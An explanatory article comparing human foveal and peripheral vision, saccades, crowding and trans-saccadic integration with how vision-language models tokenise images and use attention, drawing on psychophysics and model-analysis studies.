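# Human Foveal and Peripheral Vision, Eye Movements, and Attention in Vision-Language Models

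## How the eye and a vision-language model take in an image

Human vision is sharpest in a small area around the point a person is looking at, so people examine a scene by moving their eyes several times a second, pausing at one place after another. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can describe a photograph, transcribe a scanned page or answer a question about a chart. A VLM has no eyes to move, but it uses an operation called attention, and maps of that operation's weights look much like the heat maps psychologists draw of where people looked. Researchers often treat the two kinds of map as comparable, and sometimes as showing the same thing.

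### The eye

Vision scientists measure size in the visual field as an angle, because a coin held close and a dinner plate across the room can take up the same space on the retina. An object of width $s$ at distance $d$ spans a visual angle of $\theta = 2\arctan(s/2d)$. A screen 40 cm wide, seen from 85 cm away, spans about 26.5 degrees. A hand held at arm's length gives a rough estimate of visual angle. O'Shea (1991), in *Thumb's rule tested*, found that at this distance the thumb is about 2 degrees wide, the thumbnail about 1.5 and the nail of the index finger about 1.

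A thumbnail at arm's length is close to the size of the fovea, the central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. *Capabilities and Limitations of Peripheral Vision* (Rosenholtz, 2016) puts the fovea at about 1.7 degrees of the visual field and counts everything outside it, as much as 99.9% of the field, as the periphery. Eccentricity is the distance from the point of gaze, measured in degrees. It reaches about 107 degrees at the outer edge of vision, on the side of the temple.

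Definitions of these terms vary. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, notes that anatomists usually give the fovea a diameter of about 5 degrees and reserve "foveola" for a central pit of about 1.4 degrees, while eye doctors who map the visual field start the periphery only at 30 degrees. Here, "fovea" means only the central 1.7 degrees, and the periphery begins at its edge. Acuity declines smoothly with eccentricity, with no abrupt change at that edge.

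The retina samples the centre of gaze more finely than the periphery, unlike a camera sensor, which treats every part of the picture alike. Cones, the receptors for colour and daylight, are densest in the fovea. Some foveal cones have a nerve cell to themselves, whereas in the periphery many receptors share one. The visual cortex also devotes a disproportionately large area to the fovea. In *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision*, Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz (2020) explain why the common comparison of the eye to a camera is misleading. They describe the arrangement as a compromise under limited processing resources, with high acuity in a small region and a wide but coarser view around it. The periphery is also more prone to crowding, the failure to recognise an object because others are too close to it.

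A fixation is a pause in which gaze stays on one location, so that its image falls on the fovea. A saccade is the fast jump to the next location. *Vision toolkit part 1*, a review of eye-tracking research (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2025), gives a typical rate of two to four saccades a second, taking up about a tenth of viewing time. Each extra degree of distance adds 1.5 to 3 milliseconds to a saccade's duration, and for large jumps the peak speed levels off near 600 degrees a second. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that saccades usually last 20 to 50 milliseconds and that useful vision is largely suppressed during them. Viewers therefore take in nearly everything they learn from a picture during fixations. Even then, the eye drifts and trembles, and it makes tiny saccades once or twice a second.

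The best baseline for pictures comes from *Eye Movements in Real-World Scene Photographs* (Cronin, Hall and colleagues, 2020). They showed 100 students 100 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes for 12 seconds each, asking them to memorise half and judge the beauty of the rest. The average fixation lasted 298 milliseconds. Viewers made 2.74 fixations a second, and their average saccade covered 4.58 degrees, somewhat more than the 2 to 4 degrees that earlier, smaller studies had suggested. Saccades were longer at the start of viewing (4.94 degrees over the first five) than at the end (3.48 over the last five). Cronin and colleagues also drew a 2-degree window around every fixation. After 12 seconds and about 33 fixations, these windows covered about 13% of the picture, so most of each photograph had never come near the centre of gaze.

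These figures depend a little on what the researcher counts. Cronin and colleagues discarded fixations of 50 milliseconds or less and of 1,500 or more, as earlier studies had done. Definitions also differ. *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, a survey of 124 researchers, presents published descriptions based on how fast the eye moves and others based on what the movement is for. One describes fixations as "pauses over informative regions of interest". That wording matters for any comparison with a machine because it includes the assumption that the eyes rest where the information is.

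### The model

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to VLMs, describes how a model usually processes this grid. The model divides it into non-overlapping square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. A patch of that size holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model puts these numbers in one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the patch.

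An encoder then revises these vectors through many layers. In each layer, transformer attention adds information from other patches to every patch's vector by taking a weighted average, with weights the network computes from the vectors' content. The encoder's output vectors are called visual tokens. A further step usually merges neighbouring tokens to save computation, and a final step converts the tokens to the format the language model uses for text.

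The model also turns the user's question into text tokens, which represent words and pieces of words. In the standard pipeline, as *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes it, the language model receives the visual tokens as a sequence, along with the question's tokens. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step its attention layers can draw on the image, the question and the words already written. The language model is generally much larger than the image encoder. In DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM for reading documents, the encoder has about 380 million parameters (learned numbers) and the language model has 3 billion.

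*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 1,024 / 16 = 64 patches along each side, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 patch tokens. Each token represents an area of the same size at the same resolution, whether that area contains a face, a line of small print or empty sky. All 4,096 are present at once. Partway through the encoder, a compression step reduces them sixteenfold, to 256, evenly across the whole image.

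Other models use a similar scheme with different numbers. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 14-pixel patches, which again makes 4,096, and averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Qwen3.8's encoder merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token covering 32 by 32 pixels, so the example image would produce 1,024 tokens. Some models first split a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately, so patches in different tiles cannot exchange information until they reach the language model. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model with no encoder, Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which a single linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the language model.

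*Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), which builds on the DeepSeek encoder, points out that the model encodes the visual tokens once and leaves them unchanged however long the output gets. A person transcribing a page has to keep bringing new words to the fovea, whereas the model has the whole page in its input before it writes the first word, unless its designers have given it a tool for cropping and zooming.

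Some arithmetic helps to set the two systems side by side. In the experiment by Cronin and colleagues the photographs were 1,024 pixels wide and spanned 26.5 degrees, or about 39 pixels to the degree. At that scale a 16-pixel patch is 0.4 degrees wide and the fovea is about four patches across. If a viewer saw the square example image at the same scale, the fovea would take in about 13 of its 4,096 patches at any moment, and an average saccade would carry it 11 patches away. (If the viewer leaned closer, the numbers would change. A model has no viewing distance, and for it the size of an object is simply the number of pixels the object fills.)

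A vision-language model of this kind has no blurred periphery, but it does have a limit on detail that applies everywhere in the image. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured how much fine detail survives the Qwen3.8 encoder by training linear decoders to reconstruct the original pixels from the tokens. Immediately after the patch step, the decoders could recover even the finest patterns. At the end of the encoder, they explained at least half of the variation only in patterns that repeat every 42 pixels or so, or less often. Finer detail may survive in a form that a linear decoder cannot pick up, but the loss visibly affected the model's answers. In a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, the model counted three, although the pixels showed all four. The stripes fell across two tokens. When the team enlarged the whole photograph fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and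 the model counted four.

A visual token also carries a good deal of information about the image outside its own patch. In another test, the team encoded the same 32-pixel square twice, once within a full image and once within a tight crop. The square's pixels stayed the same, but its surroundings and the numbering of positions within the image changed. The smaller the crop, the less the two tokens resembled each other. Their similarity fell to 0.389 for the smallest crop, on a scale where identical tokens score 1 and unrelated tokens in these images scored 0.264. This dependence on the rest of the image makes it harder to interpret maps that colour in the square where a token sits.

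A language model can also fail to use a detail that is present in the tokens. The AllSpark Team placed rows of small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide and asked for a count. A simple classifier working from the encoder's tokens got every count from 6 to 20 right. The language model, given the same tokens, did well with fewer than ten shapes and failed every time with more than ten.

### The comparison

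The word "attention" came into machine learning from the study of human vision. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the idea's history, begins by describing how the eye sees only a small patch in high resolution and makes successive fixations, which restricts processing to part of the scene. It then turns to the neural networks inspired by this process. In *Saccade Attention Networks*, Estafanous (2026) calls saccades "a form of sparse attention". His system uses the attention of a large trained network to train a second one to identify which parts of an image matter. It discards the rest before a smaller network processes what is left, which cuts the calculation by close to 80%.

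People usually argue that attention weights work like gaze, giving some parts of an image a larger share in the result much as gaze selects parts of a scene for closer processing. On this view, an attention map, which shows how much weight each part of the image received, should show where the model is looking. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the resulting research practice, in which researchers extract a map from a model, record where people fixate on the same image, and measure how well the two agree. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) both score the maps of current VLMs against human fixations in this way.

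The argument combines several independent claims. One is that a model that "looks" somewhere should have uneven resolution, as people do, with fine detail in one place and coarse information elsewhere. The ordinary grid of tokens does not provide this. To give a VLM a fovea, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, had to blur the image more strongly with distance from a chosen point. Whether attention weights produce an equivalent unevenness later in the model is a separate question.

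Another claim, probably the one most people have in mind, is that a model's attention selects parts of an image as the eye does. When the eye turns to a face, it turns away from the clock on the wall, though the clock remains in peripheral vision. The comparison works only if a high attention weight similarly favours one part of an image at the expense of others.

A person views an image through a series of fixations over time, called a scanpath, and what they see at one fixation can determine where they look next. A vision-language model receives all its visual tokens at once but produces its answer step by step, computing new attention weights at each step. The sequence of those weights might therefore resemble a scanpath.

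Because the fovea covers so little of a picture at once, a viewer has to remember something from one fixation to the next to relate two distant parts. A vision-language model keeps all its visual tokens throughout processing. This might amount to a very good memory for the image, or it might mean that the model can relate distant parts without the kind of memory people use.

The last claim is that attention maps explain a model's answers, and their practical use depends on it. If a model answers a question about an X-ray and its map shows high weight over the left lung, a doctor may want to conclude that the left lung produced the answer. For that to be true, altering the high-weight regions would have to change the answer, and altering the others would mostly have to leave it unchanged. A resemblance between the map and human gaze is not enough to establish this.

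## What peripheral vision keeps and what it loses

Since the fovea covers so little of a picture at each fixation, what a person learns from the picture depends heavily on how good peripheral vision is. Rosenholtz rejects two popular but mistaken views of it, which err in opposite directions. One is that peripheral vision is nearly useless, and people recognise things only by pointing the fovea at them in turn. The other, which researchers tend to assume without stating, is that peripheral vision is foveal vision with slightly lower resolution.

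### Acuity and colour

The belief that the periphery is nearly useless owes a good deal to graphs that are accurate but misleading. A common one plots cones per square millimetre of retina against eccentricity. The curve plunges outside the fovea, and in many versions it seems to reach zero at about 20 degrees, although it really levels off near 4,000 cones per square millimetre. Density is also the less useful quantity. The finest detail the eye can resolve depends on the distance between neighbouring cones, which is roughly

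$$\text{spacing} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{density}}}$$

so a sixteenfold drop in density puts the cones only four times as far apart. At 4,000 cones per square millimetre the spacing comes to about 0.016 mm, or a twentieth of a degree. Over a wide range, spacing grows in nearly a straight line with eccentricity, a much gentler decline than the usual graph suggests.

In experiments that controlled for where people looked and what they already knew, people judged peripheral colours quite well as long as the coloured patches were large enough. This contradicts popular accounts that the periphery is almost colour-blind and that people fill in colours from memory.

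Cortical magnification, the amount of visual cortex that handles one degree of the visual field, also shrinks with eccentricity. To give a peripheral object as much of V1 (the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex) as it would get in the fovea, an experimenter has to enlarge it. One estimate of the necessary factor, for an eccentricity of $E$ degrees, is

$$\frac{M^{-1}(E)}{M^{-1}(0)} = 0.27E + 1$$

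where $M$ is the magnification. At the point of gaze the factor is 1. At 10 degrees it is 0.27 × 10 + 1 = 3.7, and at 20 degrees it is 6.4. The same formula roughly describes how the finest visible stripes coarsen with eccentricity.

Letters enlarged almost fourfold for peripheral vision can still be small, because foveal acuity is so fine. A person with normal sight can resolve letter strokes about a sixtieth of a degree wide. Multiplying that by 3.7 gives a sixteenth of a degree, or about 0.4 mm on a page 40 cm away. A letter five strokes high would then be a little over 2 mm tall, close to a capital in ordinary book print. Rosenholtz points out that people could read a page of normal type without moving their eyes if acuity were the only obstacle.

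Other abilities decline at different rates. Vernier acuity, the ability to spot a tiny misalignment between two lines, falls three to four times faster than the formula predicts, but it starts from a much finer level. Detecting motion with nothing stationary nearby is already hard in the fovea and barely harder 10 degrees away.

Two famous demonstrations have made the loss of acuity look worse than it is. In 1974 Stuart Anstis measured the smallest letter people could recognise at each eccentricity and charted the results. He also drew a more legible version with every letter ten times that size, which makes the decline look ten times as steep, and people often reprint it without mentioning the enlargement. In 1998 Anstis blurred a photograph progressively towards its edges to imitate peripheral acuity. Rosenholtz estimates that he applied about four times too much blur, and later imitations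 usually apply even more.

Everyday recognition does not need foveal acuity. Observers can name a scene and many of its objects from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. They can also recognise objects, faces and scenes in flashes too short for an eye movement, when very little of the image falls on the fovea. People who have lost foveal vision to macular degeneration also did about as well as others on a standard mobility test, whereas people who have lost peripheral vision to glaucoma or retinitis pigmentosa have great trouble getting about.

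### Crowding

Some familiar experiences suggest that peripheral vision differs from foveal vision by more than a slight loss of sharpness. Keys on a cluttered table can take a long time to find, even though they are obvious once a person looks at them. The drawing called the devil's pitchfork plainly has two prongs at one end and three at the other, but the contradiction is easy to miss because nobody sees both ends well at once.

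Crowding accounts for much of this. A lone letter away from the point of gaze is usually easy to read, but it becomes hard to identify when other letters are close on either side, even though its size, contrast and position on the retina are the same. Observers may report the letters in the wrong order, or see letter-like shapes made from parts of several letters. They rarely have trouble detecting that something is there, though they sometimes count two letters when there are three. Faces, coloured circles and slanted bars also crowd one another, as do the parts of a single complex object.

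*Peripheral vision and pattern recognition* (Strasburger, Rentschler and Jüttner, 2011) traces the idea that peripheral vision differs from blur back to 1857. The physiologist Hermann Aubert and the eye doctor Richard Foerster noticed then that people see two dots too far out to separate as something black whose shape they cannot state, rather than as a single dot. More than a century later, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin wrote that peripheral things look "as if somehow they lose the quality of form", not as if they go out of focus. One of his demonstrations is a large letter O built from small o's. Seen alone in the periphery, it is clearly a ring. With an H on one side and an E on the other, the small o's remain visible, but the large O breaks up into a cluster. Blur would have removed the small letters first and left the large one.

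The distance at which neighbours start to interfere, called the critical spacing, grows in proportion to eccentricity:

$$d \approx 0.4E \text{ to } 0.5E$$

At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, a neighbour therefore has to be at least 4 to 5 degrees from an object to avoid interfering with it, which is more than twice the width of the fovea. This critical spacing is about twice as large for neighbours on the line through the object and the point of gaze as for neighbours at right angles to that line. If it is 4 to 5 degrees along the line, it is 2 to 2.5 degrees across it. When two neighbours on the line are equally far from the object, the one farther from the point of gaze interferes more.

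This loss is much larger than the loss of acuity. *The contributions of central versus peripheral vision to scene gist recognition* (Larson and Loschky, 2009) puts the limit of resolution 13.6 degrees from the centre of gaze at roughly 5 cycles per degree, or five pairs of light and dark stripes in each degree, with each stripe a tenth of a degree wide. Crowding there extends over 5.4 to 6.8 degrees. A peripheral object can therefore be more than fifty times as wide as the finest detail the eye resolves there and still be unrecognisable because of what is beside it.

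In reading experiments, a degree of visual angle typically holds about three characters, so adjacent letters are a third of a degree apart. By the rule of thumb, crowding then begins less than a degree from the point of gaze, only a few letters along the line, although acuity would be good enough for letters much farther out. Leaning closer doesn't help much, because it increases the letters' spacing and eccentricity by the same proportion.

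### Statistics in place of shapes

Lettvin suggested that a crowded letter survives only as a kind of texture. In a texture such as gravel or woven cloth, the general character of the surface matters, regardless of where each piece lies. Rosenholtz and her colleagues turned this idea into a model that a computer can apply to any image.

The model first covers the visual field with overlapping regions. They are tiny near the point of gaze and grow in proportion to eccentricity, much as the critical spacing does. Within each region it applies filters that respond to edges of various orientations and sizes, imitating cells in V1. It then computes a set of statistics over the region, which another group had originally devised for generating realistic textures. They include the distribution of brightness values, the correlation of brightness between nearby points, and the extent to which edges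 of different orientations, positions and sizes occur together. A typical correlation between two filters, $i$ and $j$, has the form

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} r_i(x)\,r_j(x)$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the response of filter $i$ at point $x$ and $N$ is the number of points in the region. The model multiplies the two responses at every point and averages the products. From then on it keeps the averages and discards the responses themselves.

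The average records that two features tended to occur together, but not the positions $x$ where they occurred. If a region holds a single letter, only a few arrangements of its features match the statistics, so the letter can still be identified. With three letters in the region, many different arrangements give nearly the same statistics. People shown white horizontal and black vertical bars can even seem to see a white vertical bar that isn't there. Near the point of gaze, the regions are so small that this ambiguity hardly matters.

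To test the model, researchers choose a point of gaze and generate a new image whose statistics match the original's in every region. The shapes in the new image are scrambled, increasingly so towards the edges. People then do the original task while looking directly at these images, so the fovea gets a clear view of everything the model retained. If the model discards the right information, tasks that are hard in peripheral vision should be equally hard with these images.

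In 2009 Rosenholtz's group used this method on letters flanked by other letters, bars or pictures of objects. The confusions that the statistics allowed predicted how hard each letter was to recognise in the periphery. The group later accounted for three more sets of crowding experiments and has used the same approach to explain why some searches are slow. In a different test in 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli adjusted the size of the regions until observers could no longer tell apart two synthesised images that shared the same statistics. The resulting region sizes also predicted the critical spacing for groups of three letters, even though the adjustment hadn't used those letters.

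That agreement is impressive, but it comes from comparing two synthetic images. Comparing a synthetic image with the original photograph is a harder test for the model, because two synthetic images can look alike even when both look different from the original. Much of the other evidence Rosenholtz cites comes from her own laboratory, and several of the results were still under review when she wrote.

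The model also leaves some known facts about crowding unexplained. Its regions grow with distance from the fovea, which may be enough to explain why outer neighbours interfere more than inner ones. But this growth explains at most part of the difference in interference between neighbours on the line to the fovea and neighbours at right angles to it. The set of statistics is also provisional, and Rosenholtz lists motion and depth among the things a second version would have to handle.

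Crowding can ease while the image stays the same, which is a harder problem for the model. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, cite experiments in which merely preparing a saccade to a crowded object made it easier to recognise. An eye movement that has not yet happened cannot improve a fixed set of averages from the retinal image, so either the pooling changes or the brain has access to information that is lost in the model. Other studies they cite found that grouping helps, for example when the neighbours appear to form a separate pattern, and that the surrounding scene can help people identify an ambiguous object.

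Strasburger and colleagues add that when people learn to sort unfamiliar patterns into categories, they can handle only simpler distinctions in the periphery than in the fovea, and they process the patterns more slowly. The researchers consider these limits about as important as crowding and the loss of basic abilities such as acuity. Pooled statistics describe what information reaches the rest of the brain, but not how well the brain can use it.

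### Removing the centre or the surroundings

Researchers can measure what each part of the visual field contributes by hiding that part. A "window" shows only a disc around the point of gaze, and an artificial scotoma (blind patch) hides only that disc.

Larson and Loschky used both to study scene gist, which they defined as the ability to name the kind of place in a picture, such as a beach, a market or a street. They flashed photographs 27 degrees wide at 100 students for 106 milliseconds, too short a time for the eyes to move. A category name then appeared, and the students said whether it matched. Guessing would have given 50%. Students who saw whole photographs scored 95.3%. The others scored as follows:

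| Radius of the disc | Share of picture inside it | Correct, seeing only the inside | Correct, seeing only the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.4% | 57.0% | 94.4% |
| 5° | about 11% | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| 10.8° | 50% | 92.2% | 88.7% |
| 13.6° | 78.5% | 95.0% | 76.7% |

Students recognised scenes as well with the central 5 degrees in every direction hidden as with the whole picture visible. They did clearly worse when they could see only that central disc, but it made up about a tenth of the picture, so the comparison favoured the surroundings. When the two regions had equal areas, accuracy was higher with the centre visible (92.2%) than with the surroundings visible (88.7%). It was also higher with the centre visible, at 89% against 86%, when each region showed 40% of the picture. A given area of the picture therefore helps recognition more near the centre, and the periphery makes up for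 this by being much larger.

In a follow-up experiment, eighteen students saw circular photographs with a radius of 13.55 degrees for 24 milliseconds. They were equally accurate with the inside and the outside of the picture when the boundary was 7.4 degrees from the center, which put about 30% of the picture's area inside.

Larson and Loschky then asked whether cortical magnification could explain that figure. If performance depended only on how much of V1 each zone activates, the balance point should split the picture's share of V1 in half. One published formula gives the fraction of V1 that serves a disc of radius $r$ degrees around the point of gaze:

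$$v(r) = \frac{\ln\left(1 + (0.288\,r/0.22)^2\right)}{\ln\left(1 + (21/0.22)^2\right)}$$

Here 0.288 mm is the width of a degree on the retina, 0.22 mm is the radius of the retina's central pit and 21 mm is the radius of the whole retina. For the full picture, $v(13.55)$ is 0.631. Half of that, 0.316, corresponds to a radius of 3.13 degrees. A second formula, from recordings in macaque monkeys, gives 2.38 degrees. The measured radius of 7.4 degrees is much larger than both. Putting 7.4 into the formula above gives the inner disc about 79% of the cortex that the picture occupies, so the outer ring matched the disc's recognition performance with the remaining fifth. For recognising the kind of place, peripheral vision is evidently more useful than its share of V1 would suggest. The task was coarse, though, with only ten categories and no need to identify a particular object.

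Central vision helps when people search for a particular object. *On the Relative (Un)importance of Foveal Vision during Letter Search* (Clayden, Fisher and Nuthmann, 2020) describes a 2014 study by the psychologist Antje Nuthmann, in which people looked for a named object in a colour photograph, such as a blender in a kitchen. The objects were about 2.5 degrees across. The study used a gaze-contingent display, in which a computer tracked people's eyes and blurred part of the photograph, moving the blur with their gaze. Blurring the area seen by the fovea did no measurable harm. Blurring a larger central area left people just as quick to get their eyes to the object but slower to confirm that it was the right one.

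Nuthmann (2010), in *The contributions of foveal versus extrafoveal vision to visual search*, compared circular masks of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 degrees in radius. Overall, searches took longer when she blurred everything outside the circle than when she blurred the inside. In a 2013 study, she found that people need a clear circle with a radius of about 8 degrees, or 44% of the picture, to search at their normal speed.

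Nuthmann, Clayden and Fisher, in *The Effect of Target Salience and Size in Visual Search*, separated the stages of a search more clearly, using plain grey masks that removed all information from the area they covered. Thirty-six people looked for a small letter T in 120 black-and-white photographs, each 24.8 by 18.6 degrees. The mask covered either a disc 2.5 degrees in radius around the point of gaze or everything outside that disc. The researchers timed how long the eyes took to reach the letter after the first saccade and how long the person then took to confirm it.

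Hiding the surroundings added 3.7 seconds to the time people took to reach the letter but had no measurable effect on the time they took to confirm it. Hiding the centre added 0.56 seconds to confirming the letter and less than a tenth of a second to reaching it, though the latter difference was statistically significant only in the transformed data. Even so, people with the centre hidden found the letter least often, because they more often pressed the button while looking at the wrong place.

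The two masks had the same radius, but the central mask hid only about 4% of the photograph, while the peripheral mask hid the other 96%. That difference in area could by itself explain why people took longer overall when the surroundings were hidden. It explains less well why each mask slowed a different stage, so that result is better evidence that people use the periphery to find candidates and central vision to check them.

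How much the fovea matters depends on what people are looking at. Clayden and colleagues hid everything within 1 degree of the centre of gaze while people searched photographs for letters from 0.25 to 1.5 degrees wide. People took no longer than usual to reach the letter, but they took longer to confirm it. In an older experiment with arrays of letters and digits, search got worse with every increase in mask size from 0.3 degrees upwards. Masking the fovea also slows reading badly. Crowding is a likely reason for the difference. In a dense array, crowding makes the characters still visible around the mask hard to identify, while an object in a photograph, such as a blender on a worktop, may have more space around it.

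Moving scenes give mixed results. *Visual search in naturalistic scenes from foveal to peripheral vision* (Nuthmann and Canas-Bajo, 2022) found that people searching for a stationary grey ring in videos of streets and parks had normal search times even without central vision. *The Role of Foveal Vision in Static and Dynamic Environments* (Clayden, 2019) found that people did need the fovea when the display simulated their own movement through a scene. *The importance of peripheral vision when searching 3D real-world scenes* (David, Beitner and Võ, 2021) found that losing central vision impaired search only slightly in virtual reality, where viewers can turn to look around them. The mask reached out to 6 degrees but did not slow people in confirming an object that was where such objects are usually found.

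### On roads and stairs

In laboratory searches, people do one thing at a time, usually while sitting still. Vater and colleagues reviewed 60 studies of more demanding activities: 36 of driving, 18 of walking and 6 of aviation. The most commonly reported use of peripheral vision was monitoring the surroundings while looking at something else. In one experiment, obstacles suddenly appeared in walkers' paths, and the walkers stepped over or around them without looking down. People texting while walking avoided collisions even though the phone blocked their central view.

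Peripheral vision also guides movement directly. Drivers stay in their lane partly by using the road markings on either side, and they do this less well when one side has no markings. On a regular staircase, people tend to look at the first and last steps and use peripheral vision for the ones between. When experimenters blocked the lower part of the visual field, people looked at each step in turn, as they would on uneven stairs. Blocking central vision did not impair stair climbing.

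Some tasks require the fovea. Drivers in a simulator could notice from the corner of the eye that a road sign had changed, but they had to look at it to identify the new sign. In sport, players sometimes fix their gaze between several opponents and follow all of them peripherally, because each saccade takes time. A football defender may watch an attacker's hip, which reveals the direction of a run and is harder to fake with than the head.

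People constantly weigh the clearer view an eye movement would give them against the time it takes, and their choice varies with expertise, age, distraction and prior knowledge. Vater and colleagues conclude that eye movements alone are a poor guide to what people learned from the periphery. For example, someone on a staircase may use a step they never fixated to decide where to put their foot. The review is less informative about which losses in peripheral vision matter outside the laboratory, because only 15 of the 60 studies discussed visual capabilities such as acuity or crowding.

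### What a machine periphery would have to reproduce

Researchers have blurred images for VLMs more strongly with distance from a chosen point, which imitates the loss of acuity. The photographs described earlier, 1,024 pixels across 26.5 degrees, show that this blurring captures little of peripheral vision.

When a viewer looks at the middle of such a photograph, the eye can still resolve stripes about a tenth of a degree wide, or 4 pixels, at the edge, about 13 degrees away. Blur that matched human acuity would therefore remove only details smaller than that, which fit inside a single 16-pixel patch. Crowding at the same place extends over 5.2 to 6.5 degrees, or 200 to 250 pixels, the width of 13 to 16 patches. A row of letters 40 pixels tall at the edge would stay legible to a machine under this blur, but a person looking at the middle could not read it.

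Stronger blur would make the letters illegible, but it would remove the wrong information. Blur removes fine texture and sharp edges, which people still perceive in the periphery, and keeps the rough position of each light and dark area, which crowding makes uncertain. It also damages a lone letter as much as one with neighbours. Nuthmann's participants searched more slowly when their peripheral vision was blurred, so the blur must have removed information they had been using.

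An ordinary VLM encoder merges patches evenly, so no part of the image is more crowded than another. A model closer to human peripheral vision would pool features over regions that grow with distance from the point of gaze and are longer along the line to that point than across it. Testing the model and people on the same tasks would show how well it imitates them. At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, the model should read an isolated letter but fail when the letter has neighbours 3 degrees to either side along the line to the point of gaze. It should also recognise a street or a beach almost perfectly with the central 5 degrees hidden. Even a model that passed these tests would not reproduce how grouping and saccade preparation change peripheral vision in people, because those effects depend on more than distance from the point of gaze.

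## What is carried from one fixation to the next

People usually see an object twice, first in the periphery, where it is coarse and often crowded, and then at the fovea after a saccade. Suppose a mug stands 10 degrees to the left of someone's gaze. For a few tenths of a second, the person has only a rough impression of it. The eyes then jump to the mug, which takes about 40 milliseconds and sweeps the image of the room across the retina. The mug's image lands on receptors that were just responding to something else. Most people notice none of this. Researchers have asked why people don't see the sweep, and whether the rough first view still contributes anything once the sharp one arrives.

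### Vision during the jump

If the whole scene moved at the speed of a saccade while the eyes were still, people would see the motion and find it unpleasant. *Vision During Saccadic Eye Movements* (Binda and Morrone, 2018) reviews the evidence on why they miss it during a saccade. Broad light and dark stripes stay visible at saccadic speeds, which rules out the old theory that fast motion blurs everything into grey. The loss of vision is also selective, so the theory that the brain shuts down vision altogether is wrong too. People have great trouble seeing broad stripes flashed just before the eyes move, but they see fine stripes as well as ever. Patterns that differ only in colour lose little or no visibility, and some experiments found that they became easier to see.

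Researchers call this loss of sensitivity saccadic suppression. It mainly affects the magnocellular pathway, a set of nerve cells that carries motion and coarse brightness signals from the eye towards the cortex. Sensitivity to broad stripes starts to fall about 25 milliseconds before the eyes move, is lowest as the movement begins, and returns to normal about 50 milliseconds later, roughly when the movement ends.

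To find out why sensitivity drops during saccades, Morrone and her colleagues had people keep their eyes still and view the display in a mirror that rotated as fast as the eye does in a saccade. On a plain background, the mirror's motion had little or no effect on sensitivity, whereas a real saccade reduced it strongly. Image motion alone therefore can't explain the loss, and at least part of it must come from a brain signal that accompanies the eye movement.

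On a textured background, the rotating mirror did reduce sensitivity to both fine and broad stripes. This is visual masking, in which one image makes another hard to see when the two appear close together in time. Ordinary surroundings are full of texture, so masking probably hides much of the smear outside the laboratory. Masking lasted longer after the mirror moved than after a real saccade, which suggests that something about a real saccade speeds up recovery.

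The suppression seems to begin early in the visual system. Saccades suppress the flashes people see when a weak electric current is applied to the eye, but not the flashes produced by magnetic pulses over the visual cortex. Binda and Morrone conclude that suppression probably starts in the relay between the eye and the cortex, or in V1, although brain imaging shows further effects in later areas.

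People may stop gathering useful information before this loss of sensitivity begins. In an experiment from *Trans-saccadic integration of peripheral and foveal feature information is close to optimal* (Wolf and Schütz, 2015), four people looked towards a striped pattern and judged its tilt, which jittered at random every 25 milliseconds. Wolf and Schütz then estimated how much the tilt at each moment influenced the answers. This influence started to decline between 100 and 50 milliseconds before the saccade and recovered immediately after it.

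### Foveal cortex before the object arrives

V1 is laid out like a map, with each part handling its own part of the visual field. While the mug is still in the periphery, its image reaches only the peripheral part of the map. But the foveal part can also receive information about peripheral objects, as Mark Williams and colleagues found in a 2008 brain-imaging experiment described by Stewart and colleagues. People looked at the centre of a screen and judged whether two objects in the periphery belonged to the same category. The researchers could tell the objects' category from activity in foveal cortex, although no object had appeared at the centre. They could not tell it from other parts of the map that had received no image, and the effect disappeared when people compared the objects' colours instead. Williams and colleagues concluded that higher visual areas were sending information back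 to foveal cortex, a process now known as foveal feedback.

In 2013, Christopher Chambers and colleagues tested whether the feedback was useful, which brain imaging alone could not show. When they disrupted foveal processing with magnetic pulses, people became worse at telling peripheral objects apart. Visual noise or a mismatched object at the point of gaze had a similar effect. A matching object there helped, even when a second image followed so quickly that people never consciously saw the first.

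The timing supports the idea of feedback, because the interference works only when it comes well after the peripheral object, typically 120 to 250 milliseconds later. If people have to rotate the objects mentally before comparing them, the interference works later, and the delay grows with the amount of rotation. The interference is also specific to fine detail. It makes it harder to recognize something as a duck or a bird, but not as an animal. Noise at the fovea at this late stage does no harm when the peripheral objects are blurred.

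Stewart and colleagues infer that foveal processing is necessary for analysing an object's details. But foveal cortex can't restore detail that the peripheral retina never picked up, so it can at most make better use of the information it receives.

Foveal feedback may have more to do with the next eye movement than with peripheral vision itself. It disappears when people plan a saccade to somewhere else, and people who keep their eyes still in these experiments may be preparing a saccade they never make. In *Foveal vision anticipates defining features of eye movement targets* (2022), Lisa Kroell and Martin Rolfs looked for the effect when people actually made saccades. People watched a screen of flickering noise until a tilted patch appeared 10 degrees to one side, and then looked at it as soon as they could. On half the trials, a second tilted patch appeared briefly at the point of gaze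 before the eyes moved. Starting 175 milliseconds before the saccade, people detected this central patch more often if its tilt matched the target's.

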